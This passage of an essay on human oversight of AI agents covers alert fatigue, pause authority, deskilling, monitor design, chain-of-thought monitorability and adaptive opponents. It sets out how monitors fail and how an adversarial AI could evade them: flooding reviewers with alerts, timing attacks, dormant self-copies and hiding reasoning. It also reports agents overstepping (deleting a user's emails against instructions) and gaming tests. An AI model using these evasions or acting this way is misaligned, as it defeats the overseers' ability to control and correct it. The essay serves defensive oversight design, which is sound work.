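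One remedy is to have people record their own judgement before they see the software's. A reviewer at an AI company could read part of a transcript and rate it before the monitor's score appears. Liu and colleagues describe an experiment with 199 participants in which designs that forced people to think harder about AI recommendations reduced over-reliance, although participants liked these designs less. Such designs also take longer to use, so a company might keep them for a sample of cases and the most serious alerts.

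Several layers of automation make understanding even harder. Woods summarises a re-analysis of 18 aviation incidents and accidents, in which some automated systems hid the misbehaviour of others, and large numbers of alerts obscured the cues crews needed to diagnose the problem. An overseer who relies on a monitor to watch an agent is in a similar position. It helps if the overseer can open the agent's own records as well as the monitor's summary.

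### Authority

An overseer who understands a problem may still not know whether they are allowed to stop it. In the aviation cases, crews were sometimes unsure who or what controlled which functions, and automated systems could override them. In an office, habit more often erodes people's authority to step in. Staff learn to wait if every pause needs a director's agreement, or if the last person to stop a test had to defend the lost time for a month.

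A company can prevent some of this by naming one person on each shift who may pause any activity, telling everyone else who it is, and giving that person a control that works. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. It began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway and didn't stop when she told it to. She had full authority over her own email, but instructing the agent did not enforce it.

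### Time

AI agents can do a lot of harm while a person is still reading the first alert. Automation can also use up the time to respond before anyone knows there is a problem. Woods notes that when one automated system on an aircraft compensates for a fault in another, the aircraft can drift into an unusual state, and the crew may then get control back late and abruptly.

Claude Code has a milder version of this handover. If auto mode blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the software goes back to asking the user. This is a sensible precaution, but the user then has to make the difficult decisions after a long stretch of making none.

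Designers can give staff time to step in by delaying actions that nobody can undo. Suppose 2% of an agent's actions are irreversible, such as permanent deletions, and the company holds each for an hour. If staff usually need 20 minutes to notice a bad one and 10 to decide what to do, they have half an hour left to stop it. The other 98% of actions aren't held, though some tasks finish an hour later. OpenAI's 30-minute rule also gives staff time, by making a pause the default when they can't rule out a severe alert. Developers in the survey by Wu and colleagues wanted similar safeguards. More than half of their answers about what would persuade them to give agents more freedom involved making agents bounded, observable or reversible.

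### Practised skill

People may lose a skill when software does the work for them, and then need it when the software fails. The best-known recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced an AI detection tool in late 2021. In the three months before the tool arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies. In the three months afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4% of the 648 colonoscopies they performed without the tool (summarised in Zhou, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*).

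The study compared two periods and did not randomly assign doctors to use AI, so something else may have caused the fall. The researchers adjusted for differences between the patients in the two periods, but Zhou thinks some probably remained. The researchers also did not report how long doctors spent looking, which strongly affects what they find. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani notes that the number of colonoscopies nearly doubled, from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been rushed or tired. Osmani also doubts that doctors with over 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests they may have changed their habits instead.

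A Norwegian trial found no such fall. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had an AI tool, while they used it, and after it was removed. They counted colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, so their rates are not directly comparable with the Polish ones.

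| Doctors | Detection rate before AI | Detection rate without AI, after exposure to it |
|---|---|---|
| Polish, experienced | 28.4% | 22.4% |
| Norwegian, experienced | 28.3% | 27.2% |
| Norwegian, less experienced | 31.9% | 36.3% |

Neither change in the Norwegian trial was statistically significant after adjustment. The tool helped the less experienced doctors, who reached 39.5% while they had it, but the trial found no lasting gain or loss.

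Both results could be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI in some colonoscopies when they did the others without it, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may be temporary and disappear once doctors have worked without the tool for a while. That would reassure a hospital that decides to give up its AI, but it would be less reassuring for an AI company whose monitor fails unexpectedly, because its reviewers, like the Polish doctors, would have to work unaided while still used to relying on software.

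van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, object to treating every such change as a loss. A doctor who spends less effort on spotting polyps may spend more on examining hidden areas or deciding what to do next. They consider this harmful only if an institution doesn't preserve the skills it needs when the AI is missing or wrong. They recommend scheduled practice with the AI off, and separate records of how well people do with and without it. In a reply published with the letter, Budzyń and two co-authors say they designed their study to generate hypotheses, not to settle the question. The practice sessions are cheap enough to be worth adopting before anyone settles it.

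### Supervising from a distance

The people who write the rules for oversight are rarely on duty when something unexpected happens. *Distant Supervision – Local Action Given the Potential for Surprise* (Woods and Shattuck, 2000) examines this problem, drawing on military command among other fields. A distant supervisor guides local staff through plans and procedures, but only the local staff can see when events no longer fit the plan. They can then fail either by following a procedure that no longer makes sense or by departing from it without knowing what else that will disrupt.

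Woods and Shattuck say supervisors should explain their intent, meaning what the plan is supposed to achieve and which limits still apply if it breaks down. Suppose a procedure tells responders to pause a test if an agent connects to an outside website. A responder then sees agents leaving messages for one another inside the company's network. No agent has connected to an outside website, so the procedure doesn't call for a pause. But a responder who knows that the purpose is to keep every agent separate and contained has a good reason to pause the test anyway.

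The limits are just as important as the purpose. A responder who knows only the purpose might delete the messages, which would stop the agents from using them but also destroy evidence that investigators need. The instruction "Keep the agents contained, and preserve the records" gives both the purpose and the limit, and is short enough for a tired responder to remember. Supervisors can easily believe they have explained their intent when they haven't. They can check by describing a case the procedure doesn't cover and asking staff what they would do.

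### Initiative and strict rules

The case for letting overseers act on their own initiative comes from events that no rule covered. A young doctor at Mackay Memorial ordered burn ointment before anyone asked, and Ben Sliney ordered every aircraft in American airspace to land. Requiring them to wait for approval would have delayed both orders when time was short. Rules also go out of date as AI models change, and local staff are often the first to notice.

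But strict rules protect people in ways that initiative doesn't. A junior engineer who wants to pause a test the night before a product launch can resist pressure much more easily if a rule requires the pause than if it is a matter of opinion. Rules also reduce errors, because people can write them when they are rested and have time to argue, and follow them when they are tired. And rules limit favouritism. Without one, a reviewer may be quick to stop a rival team's agents and patient with a friend's, perhaps without realising it. A record of which rule applied lets an outsider check whether the reviewer treated both teams alike.

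Getting people to commit to strict rules is hard. Yan had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group decided whether to approve each action, a second relied on an automated reviewer, and a third set standing rules beforehand, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for categories such as spending money. The third group blocked the least overreach, 20 percentage points less than the first.

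This was mostly because they had decided little in advance. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and then said yes when the agent asked. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went through in this group, 133 had a person's approval. Few participants wrote strict rules, so the experiment is a poor test of them. It does suggest that people like to leave decisions for later and then don't make them well. The three designs differed in several ways, so it is unclear why this group approved more than the people who had no rules.

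A reasonable compromise is to give staff more freedom to restrict an agent than to let it carry on. They could depart from a procedure on their own judgement whenever doing so makes the agent's work slower, narrower or easier to undo. They would need a second person's agreement and a written reason to continue past a required pause, restart a test or widen the agent's access. Rules are most useful for these decisions because commercial pressure mostly favours carrying on. The exception is work that is dangerous to stop, which needs its own safe state.

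### Four arrangements and what they cost

Reserve responders are trained people whom a company can call on when an incident outgrows the team on duty. Keeping one person at work around the clock takes about five employees, since a year has 8,760 hours and one person works about 1,840 of them after holidays. Two reserves at all hours would mean about 10 salaries. On-call staff at home cost much less, but NATS's specialist took an hour and a half to arrive. Reserves can spend quiet hours on work they can drop at once, such as reading randomly chosen transcripts, which also keeps them in practice. However, managers may start to depend on that work, leaving the reserves no longer free to respond.

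A standing right to pause lets any responder halt an activity without asking first and without being punished if the alarm proves false. Liu and colleagues call for explicit protection for people who slow work down to raise a safety concern. They cite a study of 51 manufacturing teams in which members who felt safe speaking up also did more to learn from problems, although this correlation doesn't show which caused which. The drawback is that some pauses will be needless. If each needless pause wastes $20,000 of computing and staff time and there are 40 a year, the right costs $800,000 a year, and it pays for itself if it prevents a $10 million breach about once every 12 years. Managers can also quietly undermine the right by holding pauses against people at promotion time, so a year without pauses might mean either that nothing went wrong or that people were afraid to pause.

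In a rotation through hands-on work, people who usually supervise software take regular turns doing the job themselves. If each of 10 reviewers spends one day in ten reading transcripts without the monitor's scores, the company loses the equivalent of one full-time reviewer. It can keep the monitor's protection on those days by running the monitor in the background and having staff compare its results with the reviewer's afterwards. That comparison gives the company the separate figures that van de Sande and colleagues recommend, and may also turn up cases that the monitor missed.

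The cheapest way to keep people in reserve is for teams to agree to help each other, because the helpers are already employed. The teams have to settle who can call for help, how many people will come, and which of their own tasks those people may drop. Helpers also need access to the other team's systems before an incident, and each extra account is another that an attacker could steal. Both teams may have to give something up in advance, as with the hospital departments that shared the care of patients waiting for beds. The arrangement is weakest when the same event affects both teams, which is likely if they use the same monitor.

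None of the four removes the risk of relying on one brilliant team member. Liu and colleagues warn that a team can look well coordinated and still be fragile if every hard case goes to the same specialist. Sharing those cases out slows the team somewhat, since the others will take longer at first.

### The EU's rule and four modes of oversight

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act (2024) requires human oversight of AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk, including safety components in electricity and water supply. As Sharma and Pursiainen summarise the Act, developers must design these systems so that people can oversee how they work and deal with their effects. Where relevant, the measures include limits that the system can't override and overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act doesn't ban fully automated operation.

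The Act sets out what oversight should make possible, but gives less detail on the part a person should play from minute to minute. Sharma and Pursiainen distinguish four modes, which they developed for critical infrastructure.

| Mode | What the person does | Where it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Human out of the loop | Nothing in routine operation, which stays within preset limits | Actions too fast for people, such as stabilising a grid |
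| Human on the loop | Watches, and can interrupt or take over | Steady operation and maintenance |
| Human in the loop | Approves each important action before it happens | Decisions with serious consequences, such as restoring service |
| Human in command | Sets goals, limits and the points at which people must be told | Crises and unexpected events |

Users who approve every command in Claude Code are in the loop, while experienced users who let it run and interrupt it have moved to being on the loop. The evidence on approval fatigue suggests that being in the loop works only if approvals are rare and informative. Being on the loop depends much more on noticing problems in time to step in.

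Sharma and Pursiainen expect systems to combine these modes or switch between them as conditions change. This is sensible, but surprises make switching difficult because somebody must first realise that conditions have changed. If the software controls when a person is alerted, it will not send an alert when it is confidently wrong. An organisation can reduce this risk by letting people switch modes on suspicion alone, as with the right to pause.

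Article 14 also gives uneven coverage to the five things an overseer needs. It deals with authority and understanding, and it requires that overseers be able to stay aware of their tendency to rely too much on a system's output. Morey, Rayo and Woods, in AI Frontiers, criticise it for not examining how AI shapes people's decisions. That is a little harsh given the provision on over-reliance, but the nurses in their study probably couldn't have identified the wrong predictions just by knowing about a general tendency. The article also sets no limit on how many decisions a company may put in front of one person in a day, so a company could appoint a trained overseer with full authority and a working stop button, then send that person 500 approval requests in one morning.

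## How can automated monitors cope with behaviour they were not built to catch?

An automated monitor can catch behaviour that nobody listed if it judges an agent's actions against a general instruction instead of comparing them with known cases. But this kind of monitor also flags a lot of harmless work, and people have time to read only some of its alerts. A company's ability to find unfamiliar behaviour therefore depends on its reviewers' workload as well as on its monitor.

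### Three kinds of monitor

A classifier learns from labelled examples, such as 10,000 transcripts that people have marked "harmful" or "harmless", and scores new transcripts by how closely they resemble the harmful ones. An anomaly detector learns what normal activity looks like and flags activity that differs from it, so it needs no examples of harm. A language-model monitor reads an agent's actions, and sometimes its written reasoning, and judges them against an instruction such as "flag anything the customer would object to".

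The agent that filled customer records with plausible guesses would be a hard case for all three. A classifier trained on five other misbehaviours would probably give this behaviour a low score. An anomaly detector might flag the guessing if it began suddenly, because telephone numbers would start changing more often. If the agent had guessed from its first day, the detector would treat guessing as normal. A language model might detect that a new number had no source, but only if it had access to everything the agent had read.

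| Kind of monitor | Unfamiliar behaviour it can notice | Unfamiliar behaviour it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier | Variations on known cases | Harm that resembles none of its examples |
| Anomaly detector | Sudden or rare changes, harmful or not | Harm that was there from the start or grows slowly |
| Language model | Actions it can recognise as contrary to its instruction | Harm it misunderstands, or that leaves no trace in what it reads |

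*The bitter lesson of misuse detection* (2025) reports that simply asking a leading general language model whether a request was harmful worked better than any of the specialised classifiers tested. The classifiers often reacted to superficial patterns instead of actual harm.

A year later, *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) tested 33 systems from 17 developers and got a more mixed result. The best classifiers and the best general models both caught 93% to 96% of plainly harmful requests and answers, and classifiers were typically about five times as fast. General models did better against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's safeguards. Their median detection rate was higher on three of four sets of examples, and they raised fewer false alarms. Two specialised detectors were best at spotting prompt injection, which is instructions hidden in material that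 an AI model will read.

The jailbreak result comes closest to a test of unfamiliar behaviour, because a jailbreak disguises a harmful request as something else. It gives some support for using general models to catch surprises. But the researchers chose disguises they already knew, and they tested monitors on users' requests and a model's answers rather than on an agent's actions during a long task. They also did not test anomaly detectors.

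### Cheap monitors and expensive ones

Cost often determines which monitor checks which actions. Waibl and colleagues contrast a monitor that catches 95% of harm at a dollar a check with one that catches 90% at a tenth of a cent. For an agent system that takes a million actions a day, the first would cost $1 million a day and the second $1,000.

Developers can combine a small classifier with a better one that takes more compute. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Anthropic in which the small classifier screens every exchange with a user and passes the suspicious ones to the better classifier. In one version, the small classifier used about a third as much compute and passed on about 10% of exchanges. If the small one uses 1 unit of compute per exchange and the better one uses 3, checking a million exchanges takes 1.3 million units,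 compared with 3 million if the better one checked them all.

The drawback is that the better classifier never checks the actions the small one clears, so the weaker of the two determines which surprises are checked again. A company could reduce this problem by also sending the better classifier a random sample of the cleared actions. Suppose the first stage clears 900,000 actions a day and the company sends on 10,000 of them, adding 10% to the second stage's work. If an unfamiliar misbehaviour occurs 300 times a day among the cleared actions, each day's sample has about a 96% chance of including at least one case. If it occurs only once a day, the samples would probably miss it for two months.

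### Monitors that read an agent's reasoning

A language-model monitor is better able to catch unfamiliar behaviour when it reads the agent's reasoning, because the agent may explain an action that would otherwise look ordinary. Deleting a log could be routine tidying, but if the agent first writes that the log would reveal a skipped test, the monitor has good reason to raise an alert. However, the monitor then depends on what the agent writes. In *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch*, Brodsky (2026) reports research suggesting that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue.

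In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* presented models' poor control over their written reasoning as reassuring for safety. By November, OpenAI's researchers expected this reasoning to become less useful to monitors as models grow more intelligent. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), they found that better initial training helps models solve problems without writing out the steps, and that some later training can increase models' control over what they write. They call measures of these two abilities imperfect stand-ins for how easy a model is to monitor.

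In May, the AI Security Institute (AISI) drew on 25 expert interviews to warn in *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* that oversight could degrade. In December, AISI researchers Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor were weakening, some faster than the team had expected. The problem also affects monitors that read only a model's actions and not its reasoning. According to the Chinese news outlet 凤凰网科技, in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), recent models got past one such monitor more often than earlier models had.

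AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially when misbehaviour is hard to hide or takes long reasoning to carry out. In part of the work, the researchers told models to leave certain things out of their reasoning, so those results show what models can do but not how often they do it in normal use. Even so, a company that replaces a list of misbehaviours with a general language model should not assume that agents' reasoning will keep showing the monitor what they are doing.

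### How many alerts can people read?

Suppose a company's agents take a million actions a day and its monitor wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. The monitor then produces about 1,000 false alarms a day. If the review team can read only 200 alerts a day, the company has to cut the false alarm rate to about 0.02%. The quickest way is to raise the alert threshold so that the monitor flags only the actions with the highest scores.

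This is likely to remove unfamiliar cases first, because a monitor usually gives its highest scores to behaviour it was built to recognise. Suppose the agents commit 20 familiar and 5 unfamiliar harmful actions a day.

| False alarm rate | False alarms a day | Familiar harms flagged | Unfamiliar harms flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 19 of 20 | 4 of 5 |
| 0.02% | 200 | 18 of 20 | 1 of 5 |

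If the company tests its monitor only on familiar misbehaviour, it will see detection fall from 95% to 90% and may accept this in exchange for 800 fewer false alarms. It won't see that detection of unfamiliar harm has fallen from 80% to 20%.

The higher threshold is still better than keeping the old one and reading 200 alerts at random, which would find only four or five harmful actions of either kind. A better plan is to raise the threshold and keep the lower-scoring alerts for anyone with time to spare. In this example, there are about 800 such alerts a day, including three unfamiliar harms. Reserve responders who read 50 a day would find an unfamiliar harm about once every five days. That is slow, but one example may be enough to improve the monitor.

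Reviewers can also group similar alerts. If 850 of the 1,000 false alarms come from ten kinds of harmless behaviour, such as deleting temporary files, reviewers can read a few from each group and spend the rest of their time on the 150 that fit no group. This gives unfamiliar behaviour more attention, but an alert about an agent deleting something important in the usual way will be grouped with the harmless deletions.

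A low number of alerts doesn't by itself show whether AI agents behaved well or the monitor missed things. IT Brief UK reports that OpenAI's monitor of its internal coding agents checked tens of millions of pieces of work in five months and raised about 1,000 moderate alerts, many of them caused by staff deliberately testing it. The monitor also caught everything that employees had reported separately, which is a good sign, but employees can report only what they notice. AISI uses a monitor to look for cheating in tests. Its staff repeatedly adjusted the monitor to reduce false alarms and checked it against examples they had found by hand, and they treat its counts as a minimum.

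Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents, most of which were not known to have caused harm outside the companies. Large-scale testing can produce this many incidents, since 2% of 500,000 test runs is already 10,000. Mills also quotes concerns that developers would have to anticipate every way a model might misbehave, when models often use techniques people had not thought of.

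A buyer may struggle to check whether a monitor's false alarm rate is low enough. Waibl and colleagues' main set of requests includes 300 harmless ones. A monitor that flagged none of them could still have a false alarm rate of up to about 1%, which would mean 10,000 false alarms a day at this company. To be reasonably confident that the rate is below 0.02%, the company would need to test the monitor on about 15,000 harmless examples with no false alarms. Those examples should come from its own agents, because the rate may be different on other people's traffic.

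### Retraining from a few examples

Rapid response means retraining a safeguard soon after someone sees a new kind of attack. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) proposed it for jailbreaks, because attackers had publicly defeated even strong defences within hours of their release. Developers would watch for new attacks and quickly block each whole class, instead of trying to stop every possible attack in advance.

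The method starts with a single successful attack. A language model writes up to 1,000 variations on it, aimed at different harmful requests. The developers then retrain a classifier on these variations and on ordinary harmless requests. In the most successful version, they also reset the classifier's threshold so that it doesn't refuse more requests than before.

Peng and colleagues tried this on six kinds of jailbreak, with one example of each. Retraining reduced the success rate by an average of 99.6% for attacks of the same kind and 93.6% for altered versions the classifier had not seen. Across both groups, attacks succeeded about 12% of the time when the researchers retrained the classifier without variations of the examples, compared with about 1.3% when they used all 1,000 variations.

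These are good results against variations on a known attack, but they don't show that the classifier would recognise an entirely new one. The experiment also assumed that developers could identify successful attacks afterwards, and noticing the first case may take longer than the repair. Suppose people use a new jailbreak 50 times a day, and the developer takes ten days to notice it and one day to retrain the classifier. The attack would work about 550 times. Halving the retraining time would prevent 25 of those uses, while halving the time to notice would prevent 250.

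Peng and colleagues acknowledge that rapid response may be inadequate when a single failure can do great harm. It suits cases where an attacker needs many attempts or a long exchange, which gives developers time to act. The same limit applies to agents whose first failure would be irreversible.

Sometimes more examples are not enough, and developers have to change the monitor's design. Anthropic's earlier classifiers judged a user's request and the model's answer separately, and testers found two new kinds of attack that got past them. Cunningham and colleagues replaced these classifiers with one that reads the answer together with the request. Testers found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 attempts against the old design and 2 in 226,000 against the new one. The difference is promising but could be luck. At the old rate, testers would have found about four weaknesses on average in the second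 set of attempts, and would have found two or fewer about one time in five.

The final system, which also uses signals from inside the model, provides stronger evidence. In more than 1,700 hours of testing, nobody found a single method that drew fully detailed answers to all the target questions. The system flagged 0.05% of real traffic, compared with 0.38% for the earlier version. A better design can reduce both false alarms and missed cases, whereas raising the threshold reduces false alarms but misses more cases.

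Developers now apply a similar idea to agents. OpenAI, for example, used its July incident to improve its monitors. How quickly developers can retrain monitors this way depends on their adaptive capacity, which includes having people who can recognise a new case and permission to change a working safeguard at short notice.

### When automation watches automation

Aviation has decades of experience with automated systems that correct or check one another. Mike Rayo and colleagues carried out the 2025 re-analysis of 18 incidents and accidents in which some automated systems hid the failures of others. According to Woods, they also found failures in systems meant to protect the aircraft from other automation. A protective system that missed a fault could delay or mislead the crew's diagnosis, and a false alert could lead the crew to do the wrong thing.

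Hidden links between systems could also defeat backups by making two methods designed to be independent rely on the same part. Crews were central to resolving such problems by changing which automation was running and what it controlled. They could do this only if they knew the current arrangement, and automated systems sometimes changed it without making the change clear.

Rayo and colleagues conclude that people who supervise automation that monitors other automation need new kinds of information. Woods recommends giving them displays that show what each automated system will do next, given what else is happening. A reviewer at an AI company would need something similar. From a score of 12 alone, the reviewer can't tell whether the monitor read the whole transcript or stopped halfway, or whether somebody changed its instructions yesterday. A more useful display would also show when the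 monitor last caught a planted example and what it will do if the score rises, such as block the agent or only send an alert.

The study covers flights where something went wrong, so it can't show how often automation prevented trouble. It is better evidence of how layers of automation fail than of whether fewer layers would make an aircraft safer.

In 2023, Sidney Dekker and David Woods used the phrase "strong and wrong" for automation that has a lot of power and a mistaken model of the situation. Woods connects the idea to the mathematician Norbert Wiener's 1950 warning about literal-minded machines, which act correctly for the world their model describes even when they are operating in a different one. As people give software more authority, its mistakes have larger consequences.

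False alarms do more harm when a monitor can act on them. In the example with 1,000 false alarms a day, a monitor that only sends alerts wastes reviewers' time, but one that shuts down every agent it flags stops 1,000 pieces of legitimate work. Some of that work might be urgent, like the investigation at Hugging Face that commercial models' filters obstructed. Monitors should still be able to block actions, because people are too slow to stop many harmful ones. A company could let the monitor pause an action on its own but require a person to approve anything permanent, such as deleting the agent's work. That would limit the damage from false alarms, but it wouldn't help when the monitor classifies a harmful action as safe with high confidence.

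### A warning before the monitor reaches its limit

In 2021, Farjadian, Annaswamy and Woods demonstrated a flight controller that tracks its remaining capacity for manoeuvre and hands over to the pilot before that capacity runs out. This avoids a late, abrupt handover.

Suppose a rudder can turn up to 25 degrees. A growing fault forces the controller to use 2 more degrees every minute just to fly straight, and it needs 8 degrees in reserve for gusts of wind. If the controller waits until the limit to hand over, the pilot can't turn the rudder any further in that direction. Handing over at 17 degrees leaves the pilot the full 8-degree reserve, which the fault will take another four minutes to use up.

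The nearest equivalent for a monitor would probably need two measurements. The first is how much review time remains. If reviewers can read 200 alerts a day and have already received 150 by 10 a.m., the company should call in its reserves or restrict its agents then, instead of waiting for the 201st alert. The company can measure this easily, without understanding what the agents are doing.

The second is how far the agents' behaviour has moved from the conditions in which people tested the monitor. No single number measures this, but several signs could help. The monitor might start to miss planted examples, more transcripts might contain tools or languages that were absent from its tests, or two different monitors might disagree more often. If two monitors normally disagree on 1 action in 1,000 and the figure suddenly rises to 5 in 1,000, something has changed, even if nobody knows which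 monitor is right.

These signs are much less dependable than the angle of a rudder. Engineers know how far a rudder can turn, but AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) notes that the limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood. The signs can warn of a change that makes a monitor uncertain, but a monitor that consistently makes the same mistake, such as passing every guessed telephone number with a low score, may reach its limit without any sign.

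The handover would also have to differ from one in an aircraft, where a pilot can take over the flying, because no person can check a million actions a day. The monitor's warning should therefore trigger limits on what the agents may do, such as a halt to all permanent changes, until people have worked out what is different.

### When the monitor resembles the model it watches

Developers often use their strongest models as monitors, which can mean that a model monitors a copy or close relative of itself. A much weaker monitor may not understand what the agent is doing, but similar models may share blind spots. If training has taught both to treat a plausible guess as a helpful correction, the monitor will approve the agent's guesses. The same weakness let one flight plan disable both copies of the UK's air traffic software. A monitor might also be lenient towards a model like itself, which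 would be more worrying than a shared mistake.

Using the strongest model may also help less than developers expect. Waibl and colleagues found that within a family of models, more capable ones were not reliably better at detecting misuse, although newer or larger ones raised fewer false alarms. If that also holds for agents' behaviour, a company would lose little by adding an older model or one from another developer as a second monitor. The second monitor would be most useful when the two disagreed, so the company should send some of those cases to reviewers instead of averaging the scores.

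Adding a different kind of monitor may help more than adding a second language model, because models from different developers can learn the same errors from similar text. Cunningham and colleagues combined a separate classifier with a probe, a small program that reads the guarded model's internal activity. The two seemed to pick up different signals, and the combination could be stronger than either alone. Similarly, one of AISI's starkest cases of cheating set off an ordinary security alert during a cyber test.

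Some useful checks don't use AI. The company with the customer records could compare its database with last week's copy and list every telephone number that had changed without a message from the customer. This check can't determine whether a change was reasonable, but it would list the guessed numbers even if the agent and its monitor both treated them as improvements.

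## Does adaptation still work against an opponent that also adapts?

Adaptation can still work against an opponent that adapts, as long as people notice, decide and act before the harm becomes permanent. But the opponent may try to stop them. This is a serious problem for anyone who borrows methods from hospitals and power grids, because burn patients and storms don't time their arrival for when supplies or repair crews are unavailable. A capable AI system, or a person misusing one, might watch the responders and act when they are least prepared.

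### What an opponent can do to responders

People drop ordinary checks in an emergency, and an opponent can exploit this. After the explosion in Taiwan, hospital staff bypassed stock procedures for controlled drugs. That was reasonable, because nobody had caused the explosion to get the drugs. At an AI company, an attacker could create an emergency, pose as a colleague and ask for access that responders would normally refuse.

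An opponent could also overload reviewers on purpose. Suppose a team can read 200 alerts a day and normally receives 150. If the opponent sets off 850 harmless alerts, the total rises to 1,000. Reviewers who choose at random then have a 20% chance of reading the one that matters.

The opponent could also wait until the company cuts its reserve responders after a quiet spell. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) describes a version of this in which an AI system leaves dormant copies of itself and starts again when people relax their restrictions. Returning to normal quickly, which is a success for a hospital, could therefore be a mistake here.

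So far, there is more evidence of persistence than of this kind of strategy. OpenAI's agents got round the July repairs within days, but they seem to have been trying to cheat on a test rather than defeat the people watching them. The objection still matters because overseers will have to deal with more capable systems and determined human attackers.

### Harm that allows no second try

Another objection applies even without an opponent. Organisations build adaptive capacity partly by learning from small failures, as the hospital did when it drew 104 lessons from its 67-hour computer failure. They can't apply such lessons if the first failure is an irreversible catastrophe.

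Whether responders can help depends on a simple condition, with every time counted from the start of the harmful activity:

time to detect + time to decide + time to act < time to irreversible harm

In a hypothetical slow case, an agent starts entering wrong figures in a warehouse's stock records. The company keeps each backup for 30 days, so it can recover the original figures until the last good backup expires. In a hypothetical fast case, an agent starts preparing a file of medical records and publishes it 20 minutes later, after which nobody can recall it.

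| | Slow case | Fast case |
|---|---|---|
| Time to detect | 9 days | 10 minutes |
| Time to decide | 1 day | 15 minutes |
| Time to act | 2 days | 5 minutes |
| Total | 12 days | 30 minutes |
| Time to irreversible harm | 30 days | 20 minutes |

Responders have 18 days to spare in the slow case but are 10 minutes late in the fast one. Doubling the monitor's speed would save only 5 minutes. If the person on duty could pause the agent without asking anyone, the decision might take 3 minutes instead of 15. That would cut the total to 18 minutes, which is just in time.

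An opponent can change these numbers. In the slow case, an agent that knew about the backups could keep its errors too small to notice until the last good backup had expired. In the fast case, it could start its attack while the person on duty was busy with a false alarm. A company that estimates its response times from ordinary faults will therefore be too optimistic about deliberate attacks, so it needs a wide margin.

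Some harms will not meet the condition however well people prepare. Gruetzemacher notes that certain kinds of loss of control could happen faster than people can make decisions. Adaptive capacity cannot deal with those, so the developer has to prevent them with automatic barriers or by not releasing the model.

### Fixed defences face the same opponent

Defences that never change are also vulnerable to an adaptive opponent, often more so than defences that adapt, because attackers have more time to study a fixed defence. Suppose one attempt in 1,000 gets past a filter. An attacker who makes 1,000 independent attempts, which can be spread over a year, has about a 63% chance of at least one success. If the defenders notice the attempts and change the filter after the first 100, the attacker has had only about a 10% chance of success and has to start again.

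This advantage disappears if the attacker can practise on a private copy of the filter, where the defenders can't see the attempts. A hurried change can also open a new gap, since nobody has had time to test it. Giving staff more freedom to restrict an agent than to widen access also helps, because an attacker who fools a responder will usually cause an unnecessary pause rather than obtain a password.

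The same approach helps against deliberate overload. If a flood of alerts automatically limits what agents may do, an agent gains little by flooding its reviewers. However, an outsider who wants to stop the company's work could do so by setting off a flood of alerts.

Barriers and responders also make each other more useful. In the fast case, a rule that holds every publication for an hour would extend the time to irreversible harm from 20 minutes to 80. Even the original team, which needs 30 minutes, would have 50 to spare. The rule applies to all files, so it works without anyone first identifying the danger, and people can use the hour to check what this file contains.

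### Armies that recovered from surprise

Armies have long had to adapt while an enemy tried to stop them. In *On Flexibility* (2011), Meir Finkel, who ran the Israeli army's combat doctrine department for seven years, compared seven cases of armies or air forces facing a new weapon or method of fighting. They recovered in four cases and failed to in the other three. Marcus (2014), in a review of the same name, explains that Finkel graded the recoveries. The best ended with an effective counter-move, the next best cancelled out the damage, and the weakest only reduced it.

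In July 1943, British aircraft bombing Hamburg dropped strips of foil that blinded German radar. British losses fell at first, but the Germans recovered by reorganising their defences and tracking signals from the bombers' navigation and jamming equipment. By early 1944, British losses were higher than ever. The attackers' new methods had given the defenders more signals to detect. AI agents that work together have a similar weakness, because they have to exchange messages somewhere and overseers can look for those messages.

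In the 1973 war, Egyptian anti-tank weapons surprised Israeli forces in the Sinai desert. Israeli tank commanders changed their tactics fairly quickly, although they had few kinds of weapons. Finkel credits an informal culture in which units acted on their own initiative. Soviet forces in Afghanistan failed to adapt because their doctrine was rigid and their chain of command left soldiers little freedom.

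These cases are good evidence against the claim that adaptation works only against nature. They do less to address the worry about irreversible harm, because each army could survive losing tanks or aircraft while it learned. An army can also recover from a surprise and still lose the war, as Germany did. Seven chosen cases can't establish how often flexible armies do better than rigid ones.

Opponents adapt too, as Egypt did when it made significant changes to its forces and tactics after losing to Israel in 1967. The foreword to Gawrych's *The 1973 Arab-Israeli War* observes that armies are often readier to reform after a costly defeat than after a decisive victory. An AI company that has just stopped an attack is in the victor's position, so it may be less ready to change, and it should expect the next attempt to look different.

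In a later article, *AI Singularity and the Growing Risk of Surprise*, Finkel assumes that Western armies will have to "invent" the last 30% of their doctrine in the field. To help, the Israeli army opens a learning centre when an operation begins. The centre collects reports of new enemy methods and sends solutions to all units within 24 hours. The army also puts commanders through exercises full of surprises, which Finkel calls a "mental vaccination".

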